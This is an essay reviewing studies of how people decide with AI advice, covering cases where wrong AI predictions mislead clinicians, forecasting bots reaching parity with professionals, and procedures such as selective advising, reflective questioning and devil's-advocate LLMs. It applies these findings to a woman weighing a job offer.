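People working with AI can do well on average and still fail badly when the AI is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, sometimes with an AI's prediction of whether the patient would need emergency attention.

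Participants performed well if they were more concerned about the patients who were emergencies than about those who were not. They did 53–67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A 100% loss means they were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger loss means they were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies.

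Suppose the AI's predictions were always at one of these two extremes, with a gain of 60% when it was right and a loss of 108% when it was wrong. If it was right nine times out of ten, the average gain would be 43%:

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% = 43%

Hospital managers who saw only this figure would probably be pleased with the AI, even though one patient in ten would be worse off. The AI would have to be right about 64% of the time to break even.

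The AI struggled with some cases that the participants found easy alone, so each could have corrected the other. Instead, the AI's misleading predictions led participants to make mistakes in those cases. The people who ran the study developed its testing method and are building software for it, so they have some interest in showing that such tests are necessary. Most participants were students, and experienced nurses might be harder to mislead.

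However, experience doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. Their accuracy was normally around 80% but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists did better than others but still made many more mistakes than normal.

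Riedl and Weidmann found the same weakness in an older experiment with 1,621 people who received an AI's advice and explanation but could not discuss it. People did worse with the advice on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain they could have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

The average from that experiment also depended on which questions the researchers chose. People and AI together had beaten either alone on all three tasks, two about the sentiment of reviews and one with logic questions from a law school admission test. When Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the possibility of different questions, the result held for the sentiment tasks but not for the logic questions.

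They contrast this experiment's results with the gains people made in conversation. The two experiments also used different tasks, people and AI systems, so conversation may not be what made the difference.

People may not notice when an AI makes them perform worse. AI Frontiers mentions a study by the AI evaluator METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked 20% faster. The study involved only 16 developers and used tools from early 2025, so current tools may well help. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a human-AI combination by how helpful the AI feels.

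### What happens as AI improves

As an AI gets better, a person has fewer of its errors to correct and more opportunities to overrule it wrongly. Suppose a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs:

| AI right | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Person right when they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | 18% | 28% | 39% |
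| 90% | 6% | 36% | 14% |
| 95% | 3% | 38% | 7% |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, always choosing the better of its answer and the person's would raise accuracy by only three percentage points. To get that gain, the person would have to identify the roughly one in 14 disagreements where the AI is wrong. If they overruled the AI in a random tenth of disagreements, accuracy would fall from 95% to 91.5%.

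Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it would have scored much higher if they had copied its answers.

Margondai and colleagues argue that people should therefore stop doing the same tasks as AI and concentrate on specifying what they want and checking the results. Specifying goals seems a sensible role for people, since the woman knows better than an LLM how much she would mind living far from her father. It is less clear that people will be good at checking, because the nurses and radiologists were in effect checking an AI's suggestions and often failed to notice when it was wrong. Margondai and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend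 inserting errors to find out how many of them people catch.

They also list things people still do better, such as handling new kinds of problems and knowing when they might be wrong. Many of their examples come from tests of models from 2023 to 2025, and they acknowledge that several gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing.

#### A tie between forecasters

Forecasting shows how quickly such an advantage can disappear. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

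| Tournament | Bots' score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

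The best individual professionals may still outperform bots. Four professionals scored higher than every bot in the summer tournament, though professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

None of these scores is for a combined team of professionals and bots, so they don't show whether the two would forecast better together. But combining them is promising while they are tied, because averaging helps most when neither side is much weaker than the other. If the bots improve much further, the professionals' errors will have to differ more and more from the bots' for their forecasts to remain useful.

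Better models may not remove every human advantage. An LLM that outperformed every professional forecaster still wouldn't know about the woman's failed move unless someone told it. Her friend's memory of the move could remain useful even after the LLM becomes better at judging what that memory implies.

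## Which ways of combining human and AI advice work?

Simply giving people an AI's answer often does little to improve their decisions. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), an interview with researcher Alex Moehring, describes disappointing results when fact-checkers and radiologists got help from AI. But the way people and AI work together can matter. In the inventory game, people who made the decisions with an LLM's advice outscored an LLM that made the decisions with occasional guidance from people.

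Researchers have tried several procedures, which differ mainly in what passes between the person and the AI:

| Procedure | What the AI receives | What the person gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revising a draft | Someone's advice | An edited version of it |
| Pointing to what matters | The situation | A warning that this decision is important |
| Prompting reflection | The question and the person's thoughts on it | More questions |
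| Supplying what is missing | A recommendation and the evidence | Facts that could improve on the recommendation |
| Selective advising | The person's first answer | Advice, but only if it is likely to help |
| Arguing the other side | The answer someone prefers | The case against it |

### One drafts and the other revises

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Harsh Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. They recruited 161 raters whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers. For each post, the raters judged the most popular human reply, another well-liked human reply, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing who wrote which.

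The raters scored both AIs above both human replies for effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness and how well the advice fitted the person's situation. They also ranked the AI replies higher overall, and by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost everything except avoiding flattery. The score for fit is evidence that AI advice is not always more generic than human advice, although the Reddit users were strangers who knew only what was in the post.

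Each rater also named one thing they would change in each reply. Kumar and colleagues used these suggestions in a second experiment, with 25 of the posts and 49 new raters. They had an LLM revise the top human reply and GPT-4o's reply in two ways, either by finding and filling the gaps itself or by making the changes the first raters had suggested. The new raters ranked the four versions:

| Original reply | Who guided the revision | Rank, best overall | Rank, long-term benefit |
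| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | LLM alone | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | LLM alone | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Raters | 3 | 2 |
| Human | Raters | 4 | 4 |

The ranking may reflect the length of the replies more than any harm from human feedback. The human replies averaged 113 words. The LLM working alone expanded them to an average of 317, despite instructions to make only small edits. When it followed the raters' suggestions, it also had to stay close to the original length, so its versions averaged only 120 words, which left little room for improvement.

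The experiment also doesn't show whether revised advice is better than the AI's own, because the new raters never saw the unedited replies. A rough comparison with the first experiment's scores suggests that revision improved the human replies a lot but barely improved GPT-4o's, except by making them less flattering. So an LLM could probably improve a letter of advice from the woman's friend, but there is less evidence that the friend could improve the LLM's advice. Nobody followed the advice, so the raters judged only how good it looked.

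### Pointing to what matters without giving the answer

An AI can tell someone that a decision is important and leave them to make it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with about 300 amateur and professional chess players from 55 countries. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only warned players that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

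Players who saw the best move improved most on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide when they had to continue alone. The warnings helped less with the immediate move, but players also did better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help led to better results than no help.

Poulidis and colleagues think that seeing the answer interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, admitted they got lazy and trusted the recommended moves without calculating.

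Another possible explanation is that the best move was too hard to follow up. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out that a move is judged optimal on the assumption that optimal play follows, which people may not manage. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning with perfect play afterwards but only 50% with this player's own play, while another gives 80% and 65%. A chess engine would recommend the first move, although the player would do better with the second. Job advice could fail in the same way. Playing two employers off against each other might work very well for a skilled negotiator but go badly wrong if the woman tried it.

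The chess result is evidence of augmentation, not complementarity, because a modern engine would have beaten all of these players. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) also draws this distinction for chess.

Warnings also worked better for experts than for novices. Experts got more than 70% of the benefit they would have got from seeing the move. If an LLM flagged the repayment clause, an employment lawyer might need no more help, but the woman could read the clause twice and still not see the problem. The LLM would also have to identify which clause matters. A chess engine can identify critical positions very reliably, but no comparable tool exists for careers.

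Repeated access to answers may also slow learning. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess students. Two groups received the same warnings, but one also had a button that revealed the best move. That group's learning gain was 30%, compared with 64% for the other group. Slower learning matters more for someone who makes similar decisions every week than for someone with one job offer.

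### Questions that prompt reflection

An AI can also ask questions that help people reach their own conclusions. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT)'s *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of this with 3,793 adults in Britain and America. BIT randomly assigned them to four groups. The first had no AI, and the second could ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help. The third had to send the AI at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but its AI had instructions to ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" instead of giving answers.

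The trial tested four biases:

- **Decoy effect:** people abandon a cheap magazine subscription more often when the seller adds an expensive option that is clearly worse than another at the same price.
- **Sunk costs:** people keep a hotel meeting room because they have already paid for it, although a better room is free.
- **Outcome bias:** taxi drivers give up the more reliable route to the airport after one unlucky delay.
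- **Anchoring:** a random number influences people's estimates of how many babies are born in the US each day.

This table gives the size of each bias, calculated from BIT's regression results. The first three rows show the difference in percentage points between people who saw one version of a scenario and people who saw the other. The last row shows the difference between median estimates after a high random number and after a low one.

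| Bias | No AI | AI optional | AI required, gives answers | AI required, asks questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoy effect | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Sunk costs | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (births a day) | 23,600 | 9,600 | 800 | 19,600 |

The AI that gave answers clearly reduced three of the biases but tripled the decoy effect. In BIT's own tests, this AI could recognise the decoy and warn that it pushes people towards the expensive subscription, then recommend that subscription because the subscription compared so well with the decoy. The AI that asked questions did not clearly reduce any of the four biases.

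People also gave up more often when they had to use the AI. The median time to finish rose from six minutes to almost ten, and the share who finished fell from 94% without AI to 70% with the AI that gave answers and 65% with the one that asked questions. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, this difference could greatly weaken or reverse some of the results. When participants later answered questions about decoys and sunk costs without AI, the groups did not differ significantly.

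The trial was a hard test for reflective questions, because most scenarios had a textbook answer that an AI could state. Questions might help more when the right choice depends on what someone wants. Participants could also send one message and ignore the reply. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which people often disregarded an LLM's advice altogether when they had to work out the answer themselves.

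The reflective AI did affect moral judgements. Far more people approve of diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five than of pushing a man in front of it to save the five. The gap was about 71 percentage points without AI and 56 with the reflective AI. BIT suggests that the AI's questions made people think about how similar the cases are. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since there are serious arguments for treating the cases differently.

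### Training an AI to supply what is missing

Byun and Wilder used a contrarian prompt to make a model's errors differ from people's. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, instead trained a model to find facts that improve on a recommendation someone has already made. They define the value of those facts as:

value = (expected result of the best decision given the facts and the recommendation) − (expected result of the best decision given the recommendation alone)

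Suppose an adviser recommends accepting 100 job offers, and accepting is right in 60 of them. Someone who knew only the recommendation could do no better than accept every time. The table shows what two extra facts would add, if each is true of half the offers:

| Fact | Right to accept if true | Right to accept if false | Correct decisions using the fact | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
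| Costly repayment clause | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70 | +10 points |
| Generous holidays | 34 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 60 | 0 |

Knowing about the clause is valuable because people whose offer includes one should usually refuse. Generous holidays make an offer more attractive, but accepting is the better choice even without them, so knowing about them changes no decisions. The model would get no credit for mentioning them.

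To train ComplLLM, Guo and colleagues first had an LLM list the facts in a large set of past cases. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each fact affected the right decision, given the existing recommendation. They trained ComplLLM on examples containing the smallest useful set of facts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for facts that improved the decision. It got no reward for facts that weren't in the text, and full reward for listing none when there was nothing useful to add.

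They tested the result with 232 people who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large group of earlier raters, and participants always saw a recommendation from one demographic group among those raters. Each person judged seven conversations with each type of help:

| Help, in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
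| None | 49.8% |
| Facts chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Direct prediction from a specially trained model | 48.2% |
| Facts chosen by ComplLLM | 60.9% |

People gained 11 percentage points from the facts and nothing from the direct prediction, even though the prediction contained more information about the right answer. They may have found reasons easier to use than a prediction. This gives some support to asking an LLM for considerations. However, the experiment had no condition in which an AI decided alone, so it shows augmentation (people doing better with help than without it) but not whether people with help do better than the AI alone.

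The method also needs many past cases with known outcomes. ComplLLM learned from about 800 conversations for the toxicity task and 6,000 medical cases for a task about heart problems. Nobody has thousands of records of people like the woman that include a friend's advice and a reliable judgement of whether the person should have moved.

ComplLLM is particularly weak on unusual case facts because its training process discards facts that occur too rarely. Rarity is also what makes a broken leg hard for a formula to handle. In interviews about the medical task, a cardiologist noticed that ComplLLM had left out one patient's history of heart problems. It could also leave out the woman's failed move, so she would still need someone who remembered it.

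### Advising only when it is likely to help

Advice can do harm when the person was already right. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-examined an experiment in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. People's first predictions were more accurate than an algorithm's in 36% of cases. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's prediction less accurate.

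So Noti and Chen trained a second algorithm to decide when to show the first one's prediction. It learned from 6,250 earlier human predictions when people tended to need help, based on the defendant, their answer and the first algorithm's answer. Noti and Chen then recruited 1,096 people, who each assessed 50 defendants. Everyone who received advice gave their own answer first and could revise it afterwards.

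Noti and Chen scored each prediction as follows, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

For example, someone who predicted a 30% risk for a defendant who then broke the terms would score 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | People's score | Algorithm's score | Advice followed exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
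| Never | 0.719 | 0.805 | n/a |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.802 | 31% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 0.800 | 68% |
| When it seemed likely to help | 0.781 | 0.801 | 74% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.803 | 72% |

Selective advice worked better than constant advice, but people who received it still scored lower than the algorithm alone. Only the group in the last row scored higher than the algorithm, and that method required knowing in advance what each defendant would do. That group's result shows how much a better rule for deciding when to give advice could improve scores.

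Noti and Chen say selective advice brought people level with the algorithm, because people who received it beat the algorithm on another measure, which subtracts the size of the error from 1 without squaring it. That measure is a poor guide here. About 30% of the defendants in the underlying data broke the terms, so someone who predicted zero risk for everyone would score about 0.70, higher than any group in the experiment.

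Constant advice seemed to have two other drawbacks. First, people ignored more of it. Even within the group that received advice at random times, those who happened to get it less often followed it more. Second, people who always saw the algorithm's answers began to imitate them. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time and were unusually accurate when they did. People with selective advice continued to predict zero, but those with constant advice almost stopped. Constant advice may therefore make people's judgments more like the algorithm's, and so less useful as a second opinion.

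Later research extends the question to sequences of decisions. Narayanan and colleagues choose when to intervene in a chess game by comparing a player's likely move with the move that would leave them in the best position, given how they usually play.

The woman's LLM has no record of when her judgement tends to be wrong, so it can't apply a rule like this. She can do something similar by asking only about the parts of the problem she isn't confident about. But she won't ask about a repayment clause if she doesn't know such clauses exist, so selective advice is better for correcting wrong answers than for catching omissions.

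### Arguing against the first answer

Chappidi and colleagues reviewed 113 papers and identified 17 roles that researchers give LLMs in human decisions. Many of these roles are tasks within a procedure, such as explaining a prediction or processing data. The main procedure not described above is to have the LLM argue against an answer someone has already given.

Using an LLM to present opposing arguments has had mixed results. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups made more accurate decisions when an LLM acted as devil's advocate against an AI's recommendation. The LLM helped little when it argued against the group's majority view, perhaps because people felt challenged and became less willing to discuss the decision. Si and colleagues found that giving people explanations for competing answers made them less likely to trust a wrong answer, but the LLM's counterarguments were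 often inaccurate.

The review also includes LLMs that give a second opinion, with or without seeing the person's answer first. According to Chappidi and colleagues, LLMs in one study did better on some tasks when they received human judgements, but an AI that has seen the person's answer may just confirm it. So the woman should hear the LLM's own view before she asks it for the case against her preference.

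### A procedure for the job offer

These results suggest a way for the woman to use both advisers, but they come from separate experiments, and no study has tested the whole sequence.

1. Before asking anyone, she writes down the facts and her worries, including her father's hospital trips, the unfinished degree and the earlier move. She leaves out which way she is leaning.
2. Her friend reads this page and adds anything she has forgotten, without seeing any advice from the LLM.
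3. She gives the expanded page to the LLM and asks it to name what it doesn't know, as in the experiment that added a list of unknowns to the prompt. After answering its questions, she asks for options and technical detail, but no recommendation.
4. She chooses the most promising plan. She, her friend and the LLM then separately list its side effects on other people, on her other goals and in later years.
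5. She combines the lists, removes duplicates and asks both advisers what is still missing. She then tells them which option she prefers and asks for the best case against it.
6. She checks any claim that could change her decision, such as the repayment terms, and makes up her mind.

The order lets each adviser contribute before the others influence them. For example, if the LLM suggests working remotely two days a week, the friend may point out that the father will never ask a neighbour for a lift, so those days must match his hospital visits.

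The procedure includes a separate search for side effects because neither people nor AIs reliably mention them without prompting. The search comes after the LLM has suggested options because each option can have different side effects. For example, remote work might protect the father's hospital trips but make it harder for her to find friends in the new city, which would matter a great deal if loneliness ended the last move.

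The procedure's most obvious drawback is the time it takes. In BIT's trial, many people gave up because using an AI took a few extra minutes, and this procedure would take an evening or more and require a patient friend. For a smaller decision, she could write down the facts, ask the LLM what she has missed, and ask one person who knows her.

Writing things down first could also make her stubborn. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked chess players to evaluate positions, then let them revise their answers after seeing another player's. Weaker players did worse than they could have because they stuck too closely to their own first evaluation when the advice was good. The woman writes down facts and worries rather than a verdict. That may reduce the problem, but nobody has tested it.

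She risks counting the same point twice because both advisers read the same page. She can note beside each item where it came from and give little extra weight to a point that both advisers took from her own account.

She may also rely too much on the LLM because its list is longer and better written than her friend's. A detailed paragraph about repayment clauses doesn't prove that her contract has one. Checking every item would take too long, so she should focus on the ones that would change her answer if they were false.
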